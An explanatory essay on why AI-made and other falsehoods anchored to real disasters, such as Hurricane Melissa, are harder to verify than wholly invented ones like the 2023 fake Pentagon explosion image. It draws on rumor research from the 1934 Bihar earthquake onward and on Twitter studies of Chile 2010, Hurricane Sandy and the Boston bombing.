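# Why AI fabrications built on real disasters are hard to verify

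## What it means to build a falsehood on a real disaster

After an earthquake, flood or hurricane, false pictures, videos and posts circulate online alongside true ones. Some describe events that never took place. Others add an invented detail, such as a collapsed bridge, a rescue or a death toll, to a real disaster. People made both kinds long before generative AI, the software that produces text, images or video from a written instruction, but the software has made them easier to produce. Someone on another continent can now create an image of a flooded street by typing one sentence.

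Two episodes show how differently these falsehoods behave once somebody tries to check them.

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an office-like building spread on Twitter (now X) with the false claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture had first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), and it reached millions through accounts such as that of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Just past 10 a.m. the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, dipped by about 0.3 percent, but it recovered quickly. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) quotes a joint denial from the Pentagon's police and the county fire department. Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, puts the fire department's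 post just before 10:30.

The picture of an explosion at the Pentagon was probably made with AI, and not very well. In *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023), an Associated Press report, the Berkeley digital forensics researcher Hany Farid points out that the grass and concrete ran into each other and that the windows did not match those of the real building. Checkers hardly needed these flaws, though. *Pentagon non-explosion is an unsettling preview of AI's ability to disrupt reality*, a blog post by the news verification company Factal, describes editors noticing that every report used the same photo. A real blast there would have produced dozens of angles and plenty of witnesses, so their absence was strong evidence that there hadn't been one. A single statement from people at the scene that there had been no explosion also refuted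 the smoke, the damage and any casualties a later post might have added. According to Factal, the episode lasted a little more than 20 minutes.

Nobody could issue a denial like that about Hurricane Melissa. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) announced at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 28 October 2025 that the storm had come ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica, at Category 5, the highest category, with estimated winds of 185 mph. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives a final count of 45 deaths in Jamaica and 95 across the region.

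On the Monday, a day before Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Jamaica, the news agency AFP found dozens of fakes about the storm, most bearing the mark of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video tool. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reports that some showed locals partying and jet-skiing as if the danger were slight. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025) describes fake scenes of sharks in a hotel pool and a ruined Kingston airport, which appeared in the same feeds as real footage from residents and news crews. Old material did at least as well as new. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*, an analysis by European public broadcasters, found that the top TikTok result for the storm during part of the day of landfall was a compilation with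 more than 1.3 million views. Most of its dozen clips had already circulated as footage of other storms. The analysis also describes a Sora clip of a man shouting in Jamaican dialect before the water sweeps him away. The clip carried a Sora logo and an "AI" hashtag, but commenters still asked whether anyone had helped him.

A lack of eyewitness posts exposed the Pentagon picture as fake, but it was much harder to interpret after Hurricane Melissa. Power cuts kept some Jamaicans from posting, so real and invented disasters could both have few witnesses online. Athena Masson, a meteorology teacher interviewed for the Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage*, argued that the lack of electricity makes very clear footage posted from the island suspicious, but this reasoning applies to only one clip at a time. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying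 real Hurricane Melissa updates* reports that viewers also began to question real video from the US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters, who fly into storms to measure them.

### Anchors and false details

An anchored fabrication is a falsehood, like the Melissa example, that attaches invented details to a disaster that really happened. The true part (the event, its place, its time or its size) is the anchor, and the invented part is the false detail. A wholly invented falsehood is a claim about an event that did not happen, like the supposed explosion at the Pentagon. Misattributed media are genuine photos or footage presented as showing a different event, place or date.

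A falsehood is built on a real disaster only if the disaster itself happened. Other true details, such as the existence of the Pentagon or the county fire department, are not enough. The event matters most because officials can deny it outright if it didn't happen, and witnesses and instruments would register it if it did. A checker can refute a report of an imaginary fire at a real building by showing that there was no fire. After a real hurricane, the checker has to refute each false claim separately, and people can post any number of them.

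Fabrications about a storm are also easier to rule out before it arrives. On 27 October, Briceño (2025), in *These clips don't show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica*, could dismiss a whole TikTok compilation because the storm had not yet reached the island. A day later that argument no longer worked. The fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a picture of flood damage in the town of Black River, which a detection tool rated 99.8 percent likely to be AI-made. Tereszcuk (2025), in *Photo That Shows Damage And Floods From Hurricane Melissa In Black River*, first said the picture was posted before landfall. It was posted afterwards, and the site corrected the article after a fact-checker at another outlet caught the error. The verdict on the picture stood, but without the easiest reason for disbelieving it, because once a storm has arrived, a photo of its damage is merely unconfirmed rather than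 impossible.

People judge false details against official figures, but even those take time to settle. The Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report 4 Jamaica* (2025) gave 19 confirmed deaths on 30 October. A post claiming 45 deaths that day would have been far above the official count but would have matched the final one.

Whether the event is real and whether the media are genuine are separate matters, which gives four combinations:

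| | Genuine media | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
| **Real event** | Old clips from Louisiana, Vietnam and elsewhere, captioned as Melissa hitting Kingston | A picture of a wrecked hospital in Jamaica after Melissa |
| **Invented event** | Footage of other weather, posted as Melissa in Jamaica a day before landfall | Smoke near the Pentagon, May 2023 |

Anchored fabrications fill the upper row, and AI images from the 2026 floods in Nepal would also go there. The example at the lower left fits least well because Melissa existed on 27 October and only its arrival in Jamaica was made up.

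AI-edited images belong between the two columns. These are real photographs that someone has partly changed with an AI tool, and they can show a real place accurately except for the detail that matters. That is the worry with pictures like the one of a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a small English earthquake in December 2025. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "AI-generated" content, which is wholly or partly new, from "AI-altered" content, where someone manipulates existing material to change its meaning. The two are often hard to tell apart from the file alone.

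### Fact-checks, Community Notes and origin marks

A fact-check is an article in which a journalist takes a claim already in circulation, sets out the evidence and gives a verdict. Full Fact, the British charity whose checks Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed, picks claims partly by their reach and their potential to harm people. Fact-checkers drop some investigations that remain inconclusive, so published checks lean towards claims with a clear answer, which many claims about disasters lack. In 60 of the 112 AI-related checks in the analysis, part of the evidence was that nobody credible had corroborated the claim, which was also strong evidence in the Pentagon case.

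On X, users can propose corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes. Other users rate each note, and it appears under the post once enough raters with differing political views find it helpful. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research in which only about 11.5 percent of proposed notes appeared. A copy of the shark-pool video did get a note, which said that AI had made both the footage and the voice.

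An origin mark shows which tool made or changed a file. One kind is a watermark, which Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, define as a signal that a tool's maker deliberately embeds in its output, for instance through tiny changes in brightness. Google's version, SynthID, is invisible to the eye. Another kind is a signed record attached to the file that lists how someone created and edited it; C2PA is the common standard for these records. A file without a mark may be a genuine photograph, may come from a tool that adds no mark, or may have lost its mark when sent through a messaging app.

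### Three questions about one clip

People tend to confuse the questions of whether the event happened, whether the media are genuine, and whether the specific detail is true, so they easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

Apparently genuine footage can be used to make a false claim about a real disaster. In the days around Hurricane Melissa's landfall, a compilation of 16 clips circulated widely with the text "Hurricane Melissa Cat 5 Kingston Jamaica with wind speed of 140mph". Full Fact checked each clip through reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. The clips appeared to be ordinary recordings of bad weather, but 15 of the 16 had been online before Melissa hit Jamaica. The opening clip, in which wind tears the roof off a building, is a mirrored copy of a video that a 2020 YouTube upload ties to Hurricane Zeta in Louisiana. Another came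 from a street by Ha Long Bay in Vietnam, and a clip of a wrecked petrol station had appeared in coverage of Hurricane Michael in Florida in 2018. Full Fact could not establish when or where the remaining clip was filmed, so it is unclear whether it shows Melissa.

Even a perfect AI detector would have found nothing wrong with this compilation. The caption itself mixes true and false details. "Cat 5" and "140mph" cannot both be right, because Category 5 begins at 157 mph. The wind speed was wrong and understated the storm.

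The image of a wrecked hospital is a harder case. It seemed to show a building with its roof torn away, which some captions named as Black River Hospital. It gathered tens of thousands of shares and likes on X, and the New Zealand Herald used it in a story before taking it down. Full Fact concluded that the image was fake and very likely AI-made, because Google confirmed that it carried a SynthID watermark and satellite pictures of the real hospital showed a different layout and surroundings. Google had said of an earlier picture, from the Los Angeles fires, that the watermark could not show how, or how much, someone had used AI on it. Although the picture was fake, Melissa did damage Black River Hospital, which PAHO listed among five hospitals with major damage.

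A reader of the post would have been right to think that the storm had hit the hospital hard, but probably wrong to conclude that there was no hospital left. PAHO reported on 30 October that all of Jamaica's public hospitals were still providing emergency services, though the five damaged ones faced further cuts. "The image is fake" is a correct verdict, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the hospital was fine.

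Whoever made that image may not have meant to deceive anyone. The earliest copy Full Fact found came from an account with the biography "Real disasters. AI visuals". Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* reports that the earliest known poster of an aerial video of the hurricane captioned it as an AI simulation two days before landfall, and that people then shared it as real footage. Whether a file is an honest illustration or a fabrication depends on how it is presented, so fact-checkers need to check the claim someone makes with it.

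*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats disclosure, production method and factual truth as separate questions. It cites a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that was labeled as AI-generated. Chinese authorities still detained the publisher, because the label did not make the collapse real.

### What researchers have compared

The main question is whether fabrications anchored to a real disaster spread, persuade and survive correction differently from wholly invented falsehoods, and whether they are harder to check. A clean test would use one kind of false detail, such as a collapsed bridge, in one medium. It would attach that detail to a real earthquake for some people and to an imaginary one for others, then follow both versions from the first post to the correction.

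Most studies compare neighbouring categories instead. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media. Miscaptioned media made up 60 percent of the images and 76 percent of the videos, which agrees with what fact-checkers found around Melissa. But these categories describe what was done to the media, so they don't separate miscaptioned clips about real floods from those about imaginary ones. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of tools for detecting AI-written text, covers only disasters. It compares original human posts, human posts that a language model has lightly proofread, AI text based on the same verified facts, and a more emotional rewrite of that AI text. This comparison is about who wrote a post, so a detector is counted as correct when it flags a true post written by a machine.

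Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues come closest to addressing partial truth. They judged 94 of their 112 cases substantively false or misleading and 18 only "narrowly inaccurate", meaning that the error made no real difference to what a viewer would believe. Their example of the second group is an AI image of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, which got the details wrong, though US forces had in fact detained him. By that test the Black River picture is a borderline case. The sample is a selection of published fact-checks, and only 15 of them concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies.

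So an answer has to combine comparisons that researchers designed for other purposes with work on rumour, belief and correction that often predates the software.

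## Why real disasters produce rumors

Research on disaster rumors goes back at least to 1934. On the afternoon of 15 January that year, an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 to 8.4 struck Nepal and northern India. It killed about 8,500 people in Nepal and between 7,253 (the official figure) and 20,000 (a relief committee's estimate) in India, where Bihar was the worst-hit region. People in Calcutta heard of the earthquake the same day, but because communications had failed, it took them two days to learn how bad the destruction in north Bihar was.

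Jamuna Prasad, a psychologist who trained at Cambridge, wrote down what people told one another in the following weeks. According to *Acts of Aid*, a history of the earthquake's aftermath, Prasad interviewed people, made notes and collected newspaper reports. In Patna, the provincial capital, he could go and see whether a story was true. Stories from Darbhanga, in the north, seem to have reached him through newspapers or other people. He stopped at the end of February, by which time the roads had reopened and people knew the extent of the damage, and resumed after aftershocks in June and August.

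Many of the stories were predictions. Some people said that 23 January would be a fatal day, or that a severe earthquake would come with the lunar eclipse. Others said that on 26 February a deluge would destroy everything or, in another version, that only Patna would cease to exist. People were so afraid of a second shock that when a gust of wind set a fan trembling in a courtroom that January, the magistrate and everybody else ran outside. They went back once a meteorologist had confirmed that there had been no earthquake. The predictions were anchored fabrications whose false detail lay in the future, so nobody could check it until its date came.

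Prasad published the collection in 1935 with a list of five conditions that make an event likely to produce rumors. The event upsets people, it is unfamiliar, those affected know little about it, they cannot verify some of what they want to know, and it concerns a whole group. He thought an unexplained change in their surroundings bothers people, so they fill in what is missing. A real earthquake meets all five conditions, while an imaginary one meets hardly any for people who live where it supposedly happened. Bordia and DiFonzo (2002), in *When social psychology became less social*, argue that Prasad identified the basic variables correctly, and that American psychologists of the 1940s left them out because they studied rumor as an individual rather than a group phenomenon.

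Prasad's work became famous because it helped lead the American psychologist Leon Festinger to the theory of cognitive dissonance. In the early 1950s Festinger was surveying research on communication, starting with rumor, and the frightening predictions from Bihar puzzled his group. They wondered why people who had just been through an earthquake so readily accepted the unpleasant idea that a worse disaster was coming. Festinger's answer was that these people were already frightened. He thought they lived where the ground had shaken but nothing had broken, so they could see no reason for their fear, and the rumors gave them one. The theory that grew from this explanation holds that people with two clashing thoughts, such as "I am afraid" and "there is nothing to be afraid of", look for a way to reconcile them. Festinger compared Bihar with Darjeeling, where the psychologist Durgananda Sinha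 had collected rumors after landslides in 1950. People there could see the damage and, by Festinger's reasoning, didn't need rumors of worse to come to explain their fear.

Festinger's reading underestimates the damage in Patna. The city was hit less badly than north Bihar, but *Acts of Aid* gives almost 150 officially recorded deaths for Patna district and describes many houses and large old buildings in ruins. The government had published those figures in 1935, so Festinger could have looked them up. Some of the rumors also came from Darbhanga, one of the worst-hit districts. The contrast between frightened people and an intact town was therefore much weaker than he supposed. A simpler explanation is that aftershocks do follow large earthquakes, people living among collapsed houses had good reason to expect another shock, and astrologers were offering dates. Festinger's mechanism may still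 work on people who feel a distant tremor and see no damage, but Prasad's collection can't establish that it does. Kelly (2025) also casts doubt on another early source of dissonance theory, Festinger's 1956 book about a doomsday group. After going through newly unsealed archives, Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. That is a reason for caution about Festinger, but it doesn't affect Prasad's list.

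### Importance times ambiguity

The best-known theory of rumor came out of the Second World War, when Americans worried about what rumors were doing to morale. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman put the conditions for rumor into a formula:

R ~ i × a

In the formula R ~ i × a, R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is, and "~" means "varies with". Because i and a are multiplied, there is no rumor if either is zero. People don't pass on stories about a subject they don't care about, even if the evidence is unclear, or about an important one if everybody has the facts.

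Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10. A woman has just felt a strong tremor. Her children are at a school across the river, and she has no idea which buildings are standing. The next morning the city publishes a list of damaged buildings, and the subject matters to her as much as before but is far less obscure. In another town somebody tells a man that an earthquake hit his street at breakfast. It would matter to him a great deal, but he was eating breakfast in that street and felt nothing. With invented numbers, the three cases look like this:

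| | Importance | Ambiguity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident just after a tremor | 9 | 8 | 72 | 17 |
| Same resident after an official damage report | 9 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| Person told of a tremor nobody felt | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The zero in the last row applies only to people at the scene. A trader in New York on 22 May 2023 couldn't see the Pentagon, so the supposed explosion was both important and ambiguous. The formula would give it a high score, which the denial then cut to almost nothing. On this theory, wholly invented falsehoods can be strong but should be short-lived. After a real disaster, the ambiguity falls more slowly and rarely reaches zero. A city's first status list may include the hospital and the main bridge but omit a footbridge, so a rumor about the footbridge remains as uncertain as before.

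The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, thought the formula named the right variables but pointed out that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship. Demonstrating it may be hard because, in the table, adding importance and ambiguity puts the three cases in the same order as multiplying them. The two versions differ noticeably only when one term is near zero, where the sum still predicts a fair amount of rumor. Importance and ambiguity also have no natural units.

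In an early field test at a girls' school, the principal abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the researchers planted a rumor connecting them with some missing examinations. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, report that when people were generally puzzled, the planted rumor spread far more and set off far more speculation if the issue was important than if it wasn't. This is good evidence that importance matters when ambiguity is high, but it leaves open whether the two multiply.

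In 1953 A. Chorus proposed dividing by a third term, the critical sense of the people who hear the rumor, which gives R ~ i × a / c. If the woman after the tremor has a critical sense of 1, her score stays at 72, and if it is 3, her score drops to 24. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow, who worked on rumor into the 1990s, came to doubt the importance term. He found that people's anxiety and their readiness to believe a rumor were better predictors than importance of whether they passed it on. With either change, real disasters are still likely to produce rumors, because survivors are anxious and a story about a collapsed house is easier to believe in a street where other houses have collapsed.

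Oh, Agrawal and Rao (2013), in *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services*, applied rumor theory to tweets about the 2008 Mumbai terrorist attacks, Toyota's 2010 car recall and a 2012 shooting at a Seattle café. The lack of a clear source contributed most to rumor, followed by personal involvement and then anxiety, which still mattered. This fits Allport and Postman better than Rosnow, since a missing source is one form of ambiguity and personal involvement is close to importance. However, a rumor is by definition unverified, so a tweet without a source already partly meets the definition, which may explain some of the link. Also, none of the three crises was a natural disaster.

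### What happens to a story in the retelling

Allport and Postman also studied how rumors change. They showed a picture to one person, who described it to a second person who had not seen it, who described it to a third, and so on. The descriptions changed in three ways. In leveling, the account became shorter and easier to grasp, losing about 70 percent of its details within five or six retellings. In sharpening, the few remaining details became the whole story. In assimilation, people changed details to fit what they expected or cared about. For example, one picture showed a Red Cross truck carrying explosives, and people turned the cargo into medical supplies because they expected a Red Cross truck to carry them.

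Allport and Postman thought that a rumor often contains a kernel of truth, but that retelling covers it with so much invention that nobody can pick it out. This fits gossip about a neighbor better than rumors about a disaster. Everyone could confirm the Bihar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa independently of any rumor, so the basic fact that the disaster happened stayed clear. People can't easily separate the true details from the false ones, because a true report of a wrecked hospital looks much like a false report of a wrecked school.

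Other researchers doubted that a laboratory chain resembles a real rumor. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in a rumor they had planted. Theodore Caplow, who studied rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific, found that many became more accurate as they spread, because men in danger checked what they heard and stopped listening to those who had misled them before. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist followed the talk about the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found that the rumor grew. Townspeople suspected a man who had employed her as a babysitter, and new stories appeared about his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Shibutani reconciles some of these findings by explaining that each report may get shorter while other reports accumulate around it.

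That matches the many simple clips about Melissa. The words "Hurricane Melissa" are the anchor. They are short, true and widely known, so they would survive leveling, and new details can attach to them.

### Improvised news

Shibutani's *Improvised News* (1966) explains rumor in terms of supply and demand. People facing an uncertain situation want news, and ordinarily they get it from the press or the authorities. When they want more than these channels supply, they piece together what they know with each other and settle on the account that seems most plausible. Anything that holds up official news, such as censorship or the physical barriers a catastrophe creates, should therefore increase rumor. Distrust has the same effect, because news that people don't believe doesn't satisfy them.

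In August 1955, floods devastated Port Jervis, New York. A week later, people fled the town after a rumor spread that a dam was about to break. The flood had been real but the danger from the dam was not, which makes the rumor as clear an example of an anchored fabrication as any from the age of AI. In *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community*, Danzig, Thayer and Galanter (1958) found that most residents turned first to friends and relatives, but a number of people warned anyone they could reach. Shibutani considers this typical of disasters. In calm times, rumors travel through established circles where people judge them critically. After a catastrophe, everyone needs information at once, new channels form, and people act on reports they would otherwise question. In Chorus's formula, this means that critical sense (c) falls just when importance (i) and ambiguity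 (a) are high.

DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define a rumor as an unverified statement that circulates when things are ambiguous or threatening, and that helps people make sense of them or manage the risk. A rumor may be true. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, survivors wondered whether the Allies had spread a fine mist of gasoline over the city, and also whether the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles. Both were rumors, since nobody there yet had secure evidence for either. Bordia and DiFonzo, in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, followed 14 rumors through online discussion groups and classified the statements people made. They describe the discussions as a shared effort to make sense of things, with participants taking different roles.

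This account is fairer to people who spread rumors than one that treats them as gullible, and it explains the warning in Port Jervis well. Someone who hears that a dam may burst loses little by passing it on and could save a life. The account explains the rumors after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 less well, because official news was not lacking. News media reported anarchy, rape and killings in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later proved baseless. If officials improvise too, more official news does not necessarily mean less rumor, and it matters more whether anyone can check the claims. The same was true in Jamaica during the power cuts after Melissa.

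### Real evidence in the wrong frame

Joint sense-making can also go wrong when the evidence is real. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) describes a case from the spring of 1954, around the time of American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific, when residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed pits in their windshields. People in nearby towns looked at their own cars and found pits too. They considered vandals, sand fleas and cosmic rays before a more frightening idea, nuclear fallout, took hold. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were reporting damage. Scientists and local officials refuted the main theories, and the scare faded. The pits were real, but people had not looked closely at their windshields before.

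Misinterpretation of real evidence is central to the account of Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors at the University of Washington. *Misinformation is more than just bad facts* (Starbird and Prochaska, 2024) divides sense-making into evidence, which is what people see, read and hear, and frames, which are the mental structures through which they interpret it. Frames also steer which evidence people notice next. In Arizona in 2020, voters correctly noticed that the Sharpie pens at polling places bled through their ballots. Donald Trump and his allies had been telling them for months that the election would be rigged, and within that frame they mistook the bleeding ink for a way to throw out their votes. Posts about the pens then strengthened the frame for others.

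Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron, in *What is going on?*, studied tweets from the 2022 midterm election in Arizona, where voting machines really had malfunctioned. They drew 479 tweets from a collection of 1.8 million and coded the evidence each one presented and its frame, meaning how it interpreted that evidence. Of the tweets that others quoted most, 82 percent offered evidence, against 45 percent in a random sample. About 94 percent of the tweets about election administration had a frame, but only about 39 percent stated it openly. Often an influential account posted a largely accurate item without comment and its followers added the accusation. About 17 percent of comments escalated the frame, for instance from a badly run election to a fraudulent one, while 27 percent argued against it.

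These are elections, where parties spend months preparing frames, and no comparable count exists for an earthquake. But the pattern also appears around disasters. After Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in 2024, the podcast *Lies and Rumors After Hurricanes Helene and Milton* (Jurecic and Starbird, 2024) described some of the rumors as bizarre and others as legitimate efforts to make sense of a frightening situation. Misattributed media also fit the account, since the Melissa compilation put the wrong frame, a Kingston caption, on real evidence, a roof in Louisiana.

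### What generative AI adds

An AI-generated picture shared after Hurricane Helene showed a crying child in a boat, holding a puppy. Some of the X posts that carried it drew millions of views, according to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). Users soon pointed out malformed limbs and a blurriness typical of AI images. The picture was fake, but the flood had hurt real families. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* quotes one user who attached the picture to the false claim that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had spent its money on migrants. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, wrote that the image was seared into her mind. Told that it was fake, she answered that she didn't know where it came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter". She seems to have taken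 it as an illustration of something she already knew, so its origin mattered little to her.

Before image generators, someone who wanted a picture to go with a rumor had to search a little for old footage, which rarely matched exactly. Now they can describe the scene they have heard about and get a matching picture before any photographer arrives. In Shibutani's terms, AI supplies pictures when the shortage of news is worst. The Sora clips of Hurricane Melissa met a strong demand for pictures of the damage before any damage had happened.

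A convincing fake picture could either increase or reduce rumor. Spiro and Starbird list photos and videos among the things that make rumors spread further, because they make a story tangible. By Allport and Postman's formula, a convincing picture should reduce ambiguity, and so reduce rumor. Both accounts may be right about different people. Someone who believes the picture stops wondering and passes it on as news. Someone who doubts it has a new question to discuss, whether it is real, and that doubt can spread to genuine footage, as it did with Melissa.

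Retelling also changes, because the people in Allport and Postman's chains had to rely on memory, whereas a shared file arrives nearly unchanged. It can still lose the text around it, as the aerial video of Melissa lost its caption. Assimilation may now happen at the start, when someone types in what they expect a flooded town to look like and the software returns a matching picture. These are inferences from older theory, since none of the rumor studies from Prasad to Oh, Agrawal and Rao involved generated images. A rumor can also make people act without a picture, as when the residents of Port Jervis left town because of a few words about a dam.

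## How falsehoods built on real disasters spread

Prasad heard the rumors of 1934 one conversation at a time and could not know how many people had heard each one. Once people were passing rumors on through Twitter, researchers could count the posts, time them and see who had objected. The earliest Twitter studies each followed a single real crisis, so nearly all the falsehoods in them were anchored fabrications. Researchers could compare these with true reports from the same crisis, but not with reports of invented disasters.

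### Chile, 2010

At 3:34 a.m. on 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of central Chile. A tsunami reached the shore minutes later, and nearly 560 people died. In *Twitter Under Crisis*, Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010) studied the disaster to find out how far people could rely on Twitter in an emergency. They described the study's design and counts again in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013).

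The researchers collected about 4.7 million tweets from the first four days that either came from accounts in Santiago's time zone or contained words linked to the earthquake, such as the names of affected towns. They picked seven stories that reliable sources later confirmed and seven that turned out to be false, each the subject of roughly 1,000 tweets or more. They then read the distinct tweets about each story and noted whether the writer affirmed it, denied it or asked whether it was true.

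For the true stories, 97.1 percent of these tweets affirmed the story, 0.3 percent denied it and 2.6 percent questioned it. For the false ones, 32.3 percent affirmed, 53.8 percent denied and 13.9 percent questioned. People in the middle of a catastrophe had been more critical than Shibutani's account would lead one to expect, and the result raised hopes that a platform could find false rumors by watching for objections. The counts for the separate rumors are less encouraging:

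| False rumor | Affirmed | Denied | Questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| Looting in some districts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |
| Villarrica volcano has become active | 55 | 79 | 76 |
| The ship *Huáscar* is missing from Talcahuano | 54 | 66 | 63 |
| Large water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| A footballer's cousin is among the victims | 44 | 34 | 2 |
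| The singer Ricardo Arjona is dead | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The supposed tsunami warning drew 605 of the 836 denials. Of the tweets about the other six rumors, 52 percent affirmed them, 26 percent denied them and 22 percent questioned them. These six still drew far more doubt than the true stories did.

The rumor of looting in Santiago met hardly any doubt. Looters really had hit a supermarket in Concepción, and 149 of the 151 tweets that took a position on the Concepción looting affirmed it. Someone who had just read about it had little reason to doubt a similar report about the capital. A false tsunami warning is easier to refute, because only an authority can issue one, and the authority can announce that it hasn't. This interpretation rests on two of the seven rumors the researchers chose by hand, so it is only weak evidence that false details meet less doubt when they resemble something true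 nearby.

Officials were not always a better source than Twitter. The authorities at first ignored the tsunami at the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, which proved to be one of the worst parts of the disaster. On Twitter, 140 posts affirmed it, four asked about it and none denied it.

Castillo and colleagues then built a program that sorted news topics into credible and doubtful ones, using signals such as question marks, links and the length of tweets. With the full set of signals, the best method classified about 62 percent of 288 topics correctly, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common class. Even that score overstates the program's ability to detect truth, because the paid raters who supplied the correct answers were judging how believable a topic looked.

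### Hurricane Sandy, 2012

Pictures were a larger part of the problem when Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in late October 2012. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues (2013) searched 1.8 million tweets about the storm for fake and real photos from a list compiled by the Guardian. They found eight fake images, which appeared in 10,350 tweets. One was a doctored view of a storm over the New York skyline, and others showed sharks in flooded streets. Sharks appeared again in the Melissa videos, this time in a hotel pool.

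About 86 percent of the tweets sharing the fake pictures were retweets. The pictures drew little notice for about 12 hours, and then the number of tweets rose sharply within an hour. Gupta and colleagues traced that jump to a few accounts. Of the 10,215 users who tweeted a fake picture, the top 30 accounted for 90 percent of the retweets. Only 11 percent of the retweets came from users who followed the person they retweeted, so the researchers concluded that in a crisis people pass on whatever they find through search or trending topics.

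That last figure is probably too low. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) explain in *The spread of true and false news online* that Twitter's records credit every retweet to whoever posted the original tweet, even when the user saw it through a friend's retweet. A woman who passes on her brother's retweet of the shark therefore appears to have retweeted a stranger. If Gupta and colleagues worked from records of this kind, their figures show whose tweets people copied but miss part of the path the pictures took to reach them. Even so, very few original tweets were the source of most of the copies, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to stop a picture early.

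Gupta and colleagues also tried to automatically separate tweets with fake pictures from tweets with real ones. Information about the account, such as its age and number of followers, gave 53 to 56 percent accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50 percent. The accounts that spread the fake shark pictures looked much like the accounts that spread real photos of the flood. Information about the tweet itself gave up to 97 percent accuracy, but the researchers warned that this figure may be high because many tweets in the set were copies of each other.

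### The Boston bombing, 2013

Two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people on 15 April 2013. The attack was not a natural disaster, but the rumors that followed show, minute by minute, how a fabrication built on a real event forms. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected 10.6 million tweets containing words such as "boston" or "explosion" over six days, with some gaps when the collection failed. They then sorted the tweets about each of three false rumors into misinformation, corrections and other tweets.

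At about 6:30 p.m. on the day of the bombing, NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running in the race. Within minutes, another user added a photo of a young runner, which Starbird and colleagues describe as a deliberate fake. The death was real, but in under an hour two users had given the child the wrong sex, a false role in the race and someone else's photo.

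| Rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or private security firms staged the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections of the story about the girl peaked in roughly the same hour as the story itself, but the story kept circulating at a low level after the corrections had stopped. The claim that the government had staged the attack came back even after the police had caught the surviving bomber. The people correcting that claim seemed to complain about the speculation among themselves, without talking to those who believed it.

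The rumor about Tripathi ended differently. In the early hours of 19 April, it went from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690. Corrections had already begun to overtake the false tweets when the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects shortly before 6:40 a.m., and the false tweets died out within a few hours. The official identification of the suspects ruled out every wrong name at once, just as the denial of the Pentagon explosion ruled out every detail of that story. No single announcement of that kind could have disproved both the invented girl and the government plot.

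Starbird and colleagues contrasted these ratios with the Chilean result, where denials were about as common as affirmations, and thought the idea of a self-correcting crowd might be too optimistic. The contrast is partly due to how the tweets were counted. The Chilean table counts each wording once, however many people retweeted it, while the Boston totals include every copy. The sample for the girl's story had 93,353 tweets but only 3,275 distinct texts. Both results could therefore hold in the same crisis if many people write objections in their own words that few others retweet, while a single sad photo gets thousands of retweets.

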